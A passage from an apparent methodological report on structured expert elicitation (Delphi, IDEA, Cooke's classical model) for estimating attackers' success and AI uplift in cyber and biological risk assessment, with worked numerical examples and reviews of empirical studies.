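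The best guess needs a definition too. The guide leaves open whether it means the average, the middle or the most likely value. Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value, then fit a curve to each estimate before combining the steps. Multiplying the best guesses directly could give a figure that is too low. If an expert's belief about a step forms a triangle from 10% to 40% with its peak at 20%, the average is 23.3%. For four such steps with independent uncertainties, multiplying the peaks gives 0.16%, while multiplying the averages gives 0.30%.

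### Practice with probabilities

Many specialists rarely express their beliefs as numbers. Hemming and colleagues suggest familiarizing them with the format through practice questions that will soon have an answer, such as questions about the weather, traffic or share prices. A few questions can't show who is well calibrated, because even an expert whose 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time has about a one in four chance of missing at least two out of five.

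The studies that Rowe and Wright review suggest what else to practise. In one, students answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. They were overconfident in these probabilities, but accurate when the researchers asked how many questions they had answered correctly in total. The researchers changed the question rather than training the students, so the result supports asking "how many out of 100?" more than it supports running a course in probability.

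People also tend to think about what makes a case special and forget how similar cases turned out. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, although the overall survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. Someone estimating how likely an intruder is to get past a company's security team should begin with how often comparable intruders succeed, then adjust for the details of this case.

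An imaginary bet can help experts estimate small probabilities. The organiser describes an urn of 1,000 balls, 20 of them red, and asks whether the expert would rather bet on drawing a red ball or on the attacker passing the step, for the same prize. An expert who would rather bet on the attacker thinks the step's probability is above 2%. The organiser changes the number of red balls until the expert has no preference.

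Finally, the organiser can ask for the chance of failure as well as the chance of success and check that they add up to 100%. Rowe and Wright recommend showing experts any inconsistencies and letting them decide what to change.

### How accurate the procedures are

In 1968, RAND compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported that, more often than not, discussion made groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

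Rowe and Wright later reviewed the experiments on the method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They found that Delphi did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

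Only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not or by an amount that could have been chance. The other two found an advantage only under certain conditions. In one of these, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That result is discouraging for a panel on attack steps, which mostly estimates whether an attacker will succeed.

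Much of this research used students and questions with answers in a reference book. The participants' knowledge seems to matter. In one study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, but less accurate on questions outside them. Specialists discussing the effect of a new AI model may be partly outside their field even if they know the attack well. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. His criticism predates many of the studies in the review, but some of it still applies, given the mixed results and the use of simplified versions of Delphi.

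The main test of IDEA as a whole was a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, starting in 2011. Hemming and colleagues report that the results supported using diverse groups and letting experts examine one another's estimates. They also cite a study by Hanea and others in which adding a discussion to a standard Delphi improved accuracy. That result appears to conflict with RAND's finding about face-to-face talk, but IDEA's experts write down an estimate before talking and revise it alone afterwards.

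Political questions are closer to questions about attacks than those about starfish or football scores are, because politics and attacks both involve people who adapt to their opponents. But the tournament's questions had answers that the organisers could check. Many of the researchers who tested IDEA also helped develop it. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that a structured protocol does not guarantee accurate estimates.

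### Choosing a procedure and using it

| | Delphi | Nominal group | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates from experts who can't meet | Listing and ranking steps | Estimates with ranges, after discussion |
| Panel size | 5 to 20 | Usually 5 to 9 | 10 to 20 |
| Time | Weeks or months | One or two hours | Two to six weeks, plus preparation |
| Anonymity | Throughout | Private writing and voting, open discussion | Private estimates under code names, often with open discussion |
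| Output | Mean or median of the last round, ideally with reasons | Ranked list | Average best guess and range, with individual estimates |
| Typical failure | Experts move towards the average without learning anything | Readers treat points as probabilities | A confident speaker sways the others |

An organiser may want to know how much an AI model would help criminals break into a company's network. They could use a nominal group to list the obstacles and IDEA to estimate the criminals' chance of getting past them. The figures below are invented, and the panel has only five experts to keep the arithmetic short.

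The first question describes 100 equally skilled criminal groups, each with three months and no AI. The experts give their four numbers for how many would get in. The second question is identical except that the groups also have a specified AI model. In the first round, four of the experts put the number without AI between 15 and 30, while expert D says 70.

The facilitator asks what could make the number so high. D explains that many groups would obtain at least one working password. The others had assumed that success meant keeping access for a day or more. The organiser adopts the stricter definition, everyone estimates again, and D lowers the estimate to 30.

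| Expert | First guess without AI | Final guess without AI | Final 80% range without AI | Final guess with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 7–47 | 30 | 1.5 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 15–40 | 30 | 1.2 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 7–31 | 15 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 15–50 | 60 | 2 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 20–45 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Average | 32 | 24 | 13–43 | 35 | 1.5 (35 ÷ 24) |

The group estimates that 24% of the criminal groups would get in without the model and 35% with it. The discussion resolved most of the disagreement about the baseline, which came from the wording, but the experts still disagree about the effect of AI. C still believes the company's defences would catch whatever the model produced, and D believes the criminal groups would keep trying until something worked. The organiser reports both views with the averages, and could ask the developer to test the model against a simulated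 company with its defences running.

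## Anonymity, pressure to agree and false consensus

False consensus is agreement that comes from the procedure, social pressure or shared sources rather than from better evidence. A reader who sees only the last round can't distinguish it from agreement that comes from learning. In the worked example, expert D cut an estimate from 70 to 30 after learning that the others were using a different definition of success. The final answers would have looked the same if D had done so only because four colleagues disagreed.

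### How a panel can agree without learning

Suppose eight experts put an attacker's chance of completing a step at 10%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%. The median is 37.5%, which is far from every expert's answer. The organiser shows them this figure, and each moves their estimate halfway towards it. The range shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30, and another round like this would cut it to 15. The panel seems to be settling on 37.5%, although nobody has learned anything about the attack.

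Dissenters can also drop out. If the three experts with the highest estimates dropped out after the first round, the median of the other five would be 10%. Tired experts who stay may move their answers toward the middle to save work, because classical Delphi asks only people with outlying answers to justify them.

An organiser who chooses the consensus rule after seeing the answers can also create a consensus. If eight of twelve experts give the same answer, that counts as a consensus under a 65% threshold but not under a 75% one. Experts who have never spoken to one another may also agree because they have read the same few case studies. This is a particular danger in biology, where there are so few cases to study.

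Anonymity deals well with only one of these causes.

| Cause of agreement | Effect of anonymity |
|---|---|
| Deference to a senior or confident colleague | Removes most of it, unless people recognise the colleague's arguments |
| Movement towards a displayed median | Leaves it in place |
| Dissenters dropping out | Leaves it in place, and may make leaving less awkward |
| Fatigue | Leaves it in place, and may make careless answers easier to give |
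| A consensus rule chosen afterwards | Leaves it in place |
| Reliance on the same case studies | Leaves it in place |

### Experiments with false and true feedback

Moving towards the median can be sensible, since the other experts may know something. Researchers can separate this from mere conformity by showing people a false median, which does not reflect what the other experts know. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) were among the first to do this, in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*.

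In a 1977 experiment, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for business degrees, answered a Delphi questionnaire with thirty factual statements. One group received false statistics about its answers to fifteen statements, and the other received false statistics about the remaining fifteen, so each statement had a comparison group with true feedback. The officers' answers moved towards those the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. False feedback also shifted the answers of officers who were asked about values instead of facts.

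Officers who saw false statistics became less confident overall. Perhaps some noticed that the figures conflicted with what they knew, but moved their answers toward them anyway. Sackman's book *Delphi Critique* calls this kind of agreement autokinetic convergence. The name comes from an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who watch it together come to agree on how far it moved.

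In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's real answers affects estimates. They recruited 144 students in Zurich for twelve sessions of twelve people. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers for two questions, the average answer for another two, and everyone's answers for the last two. The researchers paid students for being close to the truth and offered nothing for agreeing.

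Feedback made the students' answers converge strongly but did not significantly reduce the groups' collective error. It also made them more confident than on questions without feedback. With feedback, the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. In a group of twelve, the truth is most central when six answers lie on each side of it. Feedback reduced the number on the smaller side by about one, so someone relying on the middle of the range would have been more likely to miss the truth.

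A simple identity explains how this can happen. If we measure errors by their squares,

error of the group's average = average error of individuals − spread of their answers.

Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 20, and answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their average is 30, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors average 300, and the spread (the average squared distance from 30) is 200. If everyone then moves to 30, the spread falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the group's squared error is still 100. The experts may feel that the exercise helped them, because they are more accurate on average, but the organiser has the same group estimate as before and a range that no longer includes the true value.

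The experiment is not a close model of an expert panel. The students exchanged numbers without reasons, and the averages they saw could be very misleading. When asked for Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the students gave first answers with a median of 130 but an average of 2,644, because a few were enormous. The groups that saw averages became slightly more accurate, but this may have been luck, because most students guessed too low and an inflated average pulled them in the right direction. The harmful effects were also weaker on easier questions and among more confident students, so specialists in their own field may be less affected.

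The experiment is still strong evidence about anonymity. The students could not see or speak to one another, so their answers converged without the influence of rank or persuasion.

### When changing an estimate helps

Defenders of Delphi reply that experts are supposed to change their minds, and that the group's estimate improves if those who know least change the most. Suppose seven experts estimate a quantity whose true value is again 20. Three know the subject well and answer 18, 20 and 22, while the others answer 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average and the median are both 40. If those three keep their answers and the others move halfway to 40, the average improves to about 36.

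However, the median stays at 40. In a panel with an odd number of members, the median cannot change if people only move towards it without crossing it, and seeing the median gives nobody a reason to cross it. But if one of the well-informed experts explains their answer and persuades the people at 40 and 50 to answer 25, the median falls to 25.

Experimental evidence fits this argument. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and varied the feedback. Giving people individual percentiles, which show where answers rank within the group, worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them.

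In that experiment the organisers supplied the fact. Rowe and Wright (1996) studied something closer to an exchange between experts, and found that people who saw reasons made fewer but better changes to their answers. A panel that exchanges reasons may therefore converge less than one that exchanges medians, and an organiser who judges success by convergence would choose the worse procedure.

The order of the elicitation steps matters too. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* cites experiments in which groups did better when members could revise their votes after seeing other people's independent votes. But it argues that seeing other people's votes is harmful if members haven't first voted independently themselves. Delphi and IDEA both collect a private estimate first, while an ordinary meeting usually doesn't.

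### Ten experts with the information of two

Experts who exchange reasons can correct one person's mistake, but not a mistake the whole panel shares. Suppose each expert's error is the sum of a shared part, perhaps from relying on the same case studies, and a personal part, and that the two parts have equal variance (average squared error). The errors of any two experts then have a correlation of 0.5.

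Averaging ten answers makes the personal errors largely cancel out but leaves the common error untouched. If each expert's error has a variance of 1, the variance of the average is

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55.

The average of n independent experts would have a variance of 1/n, so these ten experts are worth only 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 independent ones. In general, n experts whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

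n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred experts are worth slightly less than two. With a correlation of 0.1, ten experts are worth about 5.3, so an organiser usually gains more by finding people with different sources than by enlarging the panel.

The shared error also makes the panel look more precise than it is. If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of our ten experts will typically be wrong by 7.4 points. But their answers will vary by only about 7 points around that average, because the shared error shifts them all by the same amount. An analyst who treated the experts' errors as independent would divide this 7 by the square root of ten and report a typical error of 2.2 points, less than a third of the actual 7.4.

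The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the actual correlation could differ greatly between questions. Experts may have independent experience of how often students fail at a laboratory technique, but get their views on what attackers want from the same two or three books.

### Two camps behind one number

In the earlier example, the median of 37.5% hid two camps, one at 10–15% and the other at 60–70%. It also depended heavily on who was recruited. One more expert answering 10% would have lowered it to 15%, and one more answering 70% would have raised it to 60%. The average for the hardest exercise in SaferAI's cyber pilot hid a similar split.

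Jillson (1975), in *The National Drug-Abuse Policy Delphi*, showed how often an average can hide disagreement. Her panel rated policy objectives for feasibility and desirability on five-point scales, and she averaged the ratings. Twenty-one objectives averaged "may or may not be feasible", but that was the most common answer for only eight of them. For eleven, the panel had split into camps or scattered across the scale. Votes were also split or scattered on all seven objectives that averaged "neither desirable nor undesirable".

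A middling score therefore usually meant that panelists disagreed, not that they agreed the objective was middling. Jillson compared self-described policy experts with the other panelists instead of treating these averages as findings. She sent 25 objectives back for another vote, many because the votes had split, scattered or differed between those two groups. Someone reading that a panel rated an attack step "moderately difficult" should check whether the panelists disagreed in similar ways.

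### A 13-expert panel on synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study on how synthetic biology and related technologies, including AI, might contribute to biological weapons. The researchers contacted 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Thirteen gave interviews in February 2024, twelve of those answered surveys, and ten attended online workshops. The panel came from government, military, academic, industrial and non-governmental organisations.

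The study had two survey rounds and two workshops. Consensus required at least 80% of the experts to agree on a yes-or-no question, and at least 75% on a question with a scale. The team also defined a weaker category, *tendential consensus*, which was strong if at least 75% of the answers fell within two neighbouring points on the scale, and weak if they fell within three.

If twelve experts each picked a point on a five-point scale at random, nine or more answers would fall within three neighbouring points about 54% of the time, which would count as weak tendential consensus. Strong tendential consensus would occur about 6% of the time, and full consensus almost never. Weak tendential consensus is therefore little evidence that experts agree, even though real experts do not answer at random.

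The panel reached consensus on several broad points. It agreed that experts are not aware enough of biological weapons, especially synthetic ones, and that regulation will not keep pace with the technology, although it considered the 2024 biosafety laws sufficient. It also agreed on three important weaknesses: low awareness of the risks, too little biosecurity training and poor monitoring of who has access to high-security laboratories.

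The experts agreed that raising awareness was the most effective approach, but they did not agree on how to do it. Offering incentives, their highest-ranked idea, reached only weak tendential consensus. Eight of the twelve (67%) thought synthetic agents might become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years, a share below both thresholds for consensus. Of the threats they ranked, natural outbreaks concerned them most and the deliberate release of genetically modified pathogens concerned them least.

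These results probably reflect agreement that existed from the start more than pressure to agree between survey rounds. Sabra and colleagues report that most experts did not substantially change their judgments, even after reading other people's justifications. This makes the choice of experts more important. The team found some of them through other participants' recommendations, and all worked in biosafety or biosecurity in German-speaking countries. Only seven of the twelve rated their own knowledge of synthetic agents as moderate or better. The team invited no AI specialists and later acknowledged that one might have helped.

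Other features of the design limit what the agreement means. The team designed the first survey, which had 131 items, to take 15 to 20 minutes, or seven to nine seconds per item. Questions that reached consensus in the first round did not appear in the second, so experts who had second thoughts could not change their answers. The team did not measure whether people would give the same answers if asked again. The workshops were not anonymous. The organisers tried breakout groups to reduce the effects of group pressure, but the experts preferred to talk in one large group.

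The study shows that a small network of specialists shared certain concerns about awareness, training and regulation in 2024, which is useful for someone planning a training programme. It does not show which step of a biological attack is rate-limiting or how much AI would help with that step, because the experts did not estimate an attacker's chance of success with and without AI. The detailed policy recommendations have weaker support than the survey results because the team wrote them afterwards from workshop notes. Readers can easily see these limits because Sabra and colleagues published their consensus rule, the number of participants at each stage and a list of the study's weaknesses.

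### What anonymity costs

An expert who writes "novices nearly always fail at this" is more convincing if they have trained thirty novices than if they have read one article. In an anonymous panel, the others can't tell which is true, so they may give the claim too much or too little weight. A fluent writer also gains influence that they would lose if the panel knew their background.

The organiser can attach a short description to each code name, such as "has taught laboratory techniques for ten years". This works in a large field, but in a small one everyone may recognise the expert from the description. A simpler option is to ask experts to mark each answer as based on direct experience, published evidence or general impression.

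Anonymity also makes it easier to answer carelessly or strategically. Lorenz and colleagues removed four answers as "fun moves", absurdly large numbers that students entered, sometimes to see how far they could shift the average. Experts on attacks are unlikely to do this for fun, but an employee of an AI company might prefer a low estimate of uplift, and someone seeking funding for defences might prefer a high one. Using the median limits how far one extreme answer can move the result, but several people who share an interest can still shift it.

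Outsiders cannot check the qualifications or interests of anonymous experts. The organiser can publish a list of participants without saying who gave which answer, but some specialists may refuse to take part if they will be named, especially if they work for a government or fear harassment. Sabra and colleagues listed their experts' institutions instead of their names. Readers can see the range of employers from such a list, but not how much each expert knows, and in a field this small some readers will be able to guess who took part.

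The organiser also gains power, because nobody else sees all the answers. The officers in the 1977 experiment could not have discovered that their feedback was false, because they could not compare it with their colleagues' answers. An anonymous panel can guard against this if the organiser publishes every answer under a code name, so that each expert can check that theirs is included.

### Tests to publish

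No single test proves that a consensus is genuine, but organisers can publish information that lets readers check for signs of a false one. The first-round answers are the most valuable because experts give them before seeing any feedback. If the range of answers later narrowed while the median stayed the same, and nobody cited a new fact or corrected a misreading, risk modellers should use the wider first-round range.

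Readers also need the full distribution of answers for every round, with one point for each expert, because a median and quartiles can hide a split between two camps. Answers from ten or twelve experts fit in a small table. The organiser should record the consensus rule before sending the first questionnaire, and report how close each result came to the threshold.

Experts should give a reason for each change they make. The organiser can then count how many changes corrected a misunderstanding, how many followed new evidence or an argument, and how many only brought the expert closer to the group. Experts may not admit to conforming, or even notice it, so an experiment within the panel is more reliable. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, randomly assigned experts in a working Delphi to see or not see their own first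 ratings along with the feedback. They measured how many ratings the experts changed and how far they moved towards the group. An organiser with enough experts could similarly randomise who sees the medians and who sees the written reasons.

As well as reporting how many people dropped out, the organiser should compare the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed, and recalculate the final result with the leavers' last answers included. If the leavers had given much higher or lower estimates than those who stayed, some of the convergence came from their departure.

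The most demanding test is to put the same questions to separate panels that have no contact. Suppose two panels of five have errors with a correlation of 0.5 within each panel and none between them. Together they provide as much information as about 3.3 independent experts, compared with 1.8 for a single panel of ten. If the two panels agree, the agreement is unlikely to come from a dominant member or a displayed median. But the panels must also draw on different sources, because two panels that have read the same case studies can independently make the same mistake.

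## Scoring experts on known answers and combining their estimates

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so some organisers also test their experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The best-known method is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Organisers score each expert on the seed questions and use the scores to weight that expert's estimates on the questions whose answers nobody knows.

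### Cooke's classical model, step by step

For each question, the expert gives three values, called quantiles. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

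The organiser then counts how often the truth fell into each interval. Call the expected shares p₁ to p₄, the observed shares s₁ to s₄, and the number of seed questions N. The gap between expected and observed is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a gap at least as large as T through bad luck. The usual calculation takes this chance from a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

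With 20 seeds, a calibrated expert should have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals.

| True values in each interval | Outside the expert's 90% range | T | Calibration score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

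The score falls quickly as an expert's ranges miss more answers than they should. An expert whose 90% ranges miss half the answers scores about 7,000 times lower than one whose ranges miss a tenth.

An expert could be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores information. For each seed, the organiser sets up a scale that runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave or that turned out to be true, plus 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this scale that the expert's four intervals cover, the information on that seed is

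p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the expert's information score I is the average over all the seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88, and one who answers 5, 30 and 80 scores 0.15.

The expert's weight is proportional to

C × I if C is at least the cut-off α, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 1, 0.10 and 0.0001 and information scores of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the cut-off for calibration is 0.05. The third expert gets no weight, despite giving the narrowest ranges, because 0.0001 is below the cut-off. Multiplying the two scores for each of the other experts gives 0.5 and 0.1, so they get 83% and 17% of the weight. To choose the cut-off, the organiser tries different values, scores each resulting weighted combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the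 highest score.

### What the calibration score rewards

The calibration score measures whether experts' stated uncertainty matches how often they are wrong, which is different from how much they know. In the last row of the table, every true value fell within the expert's 90% range, but the score is only 0.24 because the ranges should have missed two. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who gave the same answers to ten seeds, except that one expert's medians exactly matched the true values on four of them. That expert scored only 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it.

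Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, compares two imaginary weather forecasters who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days. When the first says 5%, it rains on 5% of those days, and so on up to 95%. The second uses the same percentages equally often, but it never rains when they say 45% or less and always rains when they say 55% or more. The second forecaster is better at telling wet days from dry ones, and gets the better score, 0.835 to 0.665, under a common rule that scores each forecast separately. Cooke prefers the first, whose percentages match how often it rains. A risk modeller who multiplies percentages also needs them to match actual frequencies, but someone who only wants to know which attack step is hardest might do better with the second forecaster.

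Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest on each question. The formula gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the expert whose ranges contained all 20 answers could have raised their score from 0.24 to 1 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low. Cooke's defence is that honest reporting gives the best expected score over a large number of questions. Ten or twenty questions is not a large number, but an expert would need to know several of the answers to exploit the formula.

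Most experts instead give ranges that are too narrow. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Combinations of experts did much better. Only 6.7% of 222 combinations from 74 studies scored below 0.05, and a third of those 222 combinations weighted every expert equally. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining experts, whatever the weights.

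### Do the weights help on new questions?

Performance weights nearly always look better on the seeds that produced them, so a fair test needs other questions. The answers to the questions a panel was set up to address rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and they averaged the results over all 45.

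They did this for 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights had the higher combined score (C × I) in 26 of them, which would happen about one time in a thousand if neither method were better. Their score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 7.5 in one study to 0.44 in another, where equal weights scored more than twice as high. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

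The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. Equal weights had a slightly better average calibration score on the held-out seeds, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights made up for this with much higher information scores, about double those of equal weights in Colson and Cooke's analysis. A government worried mainly about underestimating the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

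Clemen had earlier tested performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found that they beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is biased. For example, one expert might say that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another might say 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. But if the organiser removes one tail to use as a test, the first expert has the better record on the remaining tosses and gets four times the second expert's weight. The combination then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head lowers the chance given to heads by the same amount, so the test penalises the combination whichever toss is left out.

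Cooke instead split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but the comparisons come in pairs from the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. Lin and Cheng also left out one seed at a time in two later analyses, and found that performance weights were significantly better across 28 studies but not across 40. Colson and Cooke found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

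Another objection is that the tests use the same formula as the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that judging the methods by calibration times information may automatically favour the method that optimises that product. Colson and Cooke cite some evidence that uses a different measure. In an analysis by Eggstaff and others of 62 studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions on held-out seeds.

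Cooke and colleagues also compared both methods with averaging the experts' medians. That average had typical errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weighted one. The equal-weighted combination's errors were therefore only about 1.13 times as large as the performance-weighted one's. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and combining those.

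The differences between experts could also be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would make no difference if everyone were equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimated that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The result shows that experts differ consistently across a set of seeds, but whether those differences carry over to questions about attacks depends on how similar the seeds are to those questions.

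The newest criticism is that seeds are often not independent. Suppose all the seeds concern ransomware in different countries, and an unexpected police operation cuts attacks everywhere. Every expert will then estimate too high on every seed, though each made only one mistake. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered 20 related seeds. A valid test should give about 5% of them a score below 0.05, but with strong dependence about 25% scored that low. In two real panels, he estimated that the 21 seeds on political violence carried only as much information as about 11 independent ones, and the 18 seeds on terrorism and conflict only as much as about 13.

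Calleo's correction makes the scores easier to interpret, but in his simulations it did not improve the combined forecasts. Whether the weights used a cut-off mattered more. On new questions, weights with the best-scoring cut-off ranged from 1% worse to 6% better than equal weights, while weights without a cut-off were 13% to 19% better. The experts were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to real panels, but the results suggest that an organiser with few seeds should keep every expert in and let the weights vary.

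Cooke co-wrote the analyses of 33 and 49 studies, which favour his own method. But Eggstaff and others, whose analysis of 62 studies he did not co-write, also found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. An organiser with good seeds should therefore calculate performance weights, but should publish the equal-weighted result too, because a large difference between the two results shows that the estimate depends heavily on the seeds.

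### Finding fair seeds for attacks

Seed questions should resemble the real questions in subject and format. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation, such as figures in a report due next month. The next best choices are existing but little-known results from the same field, or future results from a neighbouring one. If a panel will estimate how many of 100 criminal groups get into a network, its seed questions should also be about counts or percentages, not dates or yes-or-no events.

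Nobody observes an attacker's chance of success directly, so the seed questions have to be about results that someone can count. There are three plausible sources of such results.

| Source of seeds | Relevance | Safety | Risk that experts know the answer | Missing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results of harmless laboratory trials | High for novices' laboratory skill, low for planning or acquiring materials | Good if neither the task nor the results help with a dangerous one | Low before publication, except for the trial's staff and their colleagues | Few, if the trial counts everyone who started |
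| Results of security contests | Moderate, because contests have clear goals and often no defenders | Usually good, because organisers design the exercises for public use | High once solutions are online, low for a future contest | Many, if the seed uses only the fastest or successful teams |
| Incident statistics | High for common cybercrime, very low for biological attacks | Good for national or yearly totals | Low for a future report, high for a past one | Many, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and reported |

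Laboratory trials are the best of these for biology. The eight-week trial with novices could supply seeds because it measured success rates for several tasks, with and without language models. These seeds can also test experts' judgment about AI, which matters because an expert may know exactly how often students fail at a technique but not how much a chatbot would help them. Ordinary contest results and incident statistics can't test this judgment unless they record who used AI.

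Contest results are easy to find, but the fastest solve time is a poor measure of how hard an exercise was for a typical team. The share of teams that solved it within the time limit makes a better seed question, because it also counts the teams that failed. Asking about a contest that has not yet taken place is better still, since nobody can look up the answers.

With incident statistics, the organiser should ask for exactly what the source will record. A question about how many ransomware complaints the FBI's centre will receive next year will have a clear answer, but the total number of ransomware attacks may never be known. However, an expert could do well on the complaints question by understanding what makes victims report an attack, and still know little about why attacks fail. Statistics on known attacks are therefore better for testing estimates of how often attacks happen than estimates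 of how hard they are.

If the answers to seed questions already exist, experts who take the questionnaire home, as they do in IDEA, could look them up, and the seeds would test how well they search. Hanea and Nane recommend that experts answer these seeds with the facilitator present, in person or by video. They add that anyone who helped write the seeds can't be a panellist.

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions, and Clemen thought the model probably needed more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Twenty seeds require 60 more numbers from experts who may already be tired. Taking all the seeds from one trial doesn't solve the problem, because the results share the same novices and instructors. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds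 has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent seeds.

In biology, an organiser may find only four or five suitable questions. It is then better to use them as practice, show the experts how they did, and weight everyone equally.

### Means, medians and log-odds

With or without weights, the organiser needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five experts put an attacker's chance of passing a step at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

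The *mean* is 13.6%, and most of it comes from the expert who said 50%. Averaging makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody knows which, because the step then has a one in five chance of being easy. The *median* is 5% and would stay there even if the highest answer rose to 90%. Using it protects against misreadings and strategic answers, but can also discard the insight of an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

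*Log-odds pooling* converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability, which is 6.1% here. It gives weight to the difference between 1% and 2%, which hardly affects a mean, so it suits rare events. But it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the expert who said 1% had said 0.001%, the log-odds result would fall to 1.6%, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the result zero whatever the other experts said.

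Combining ranges needs more care. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts, one 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1 and the other 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and contains none of the values either expert thinks likely. Averaging their probability distributions instead spreads the result over both ranges. This objection applies to IDEA, which usually averages everyone's lowest and highest values. Averaging the ranges produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

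### Two experts and two bottlenecks

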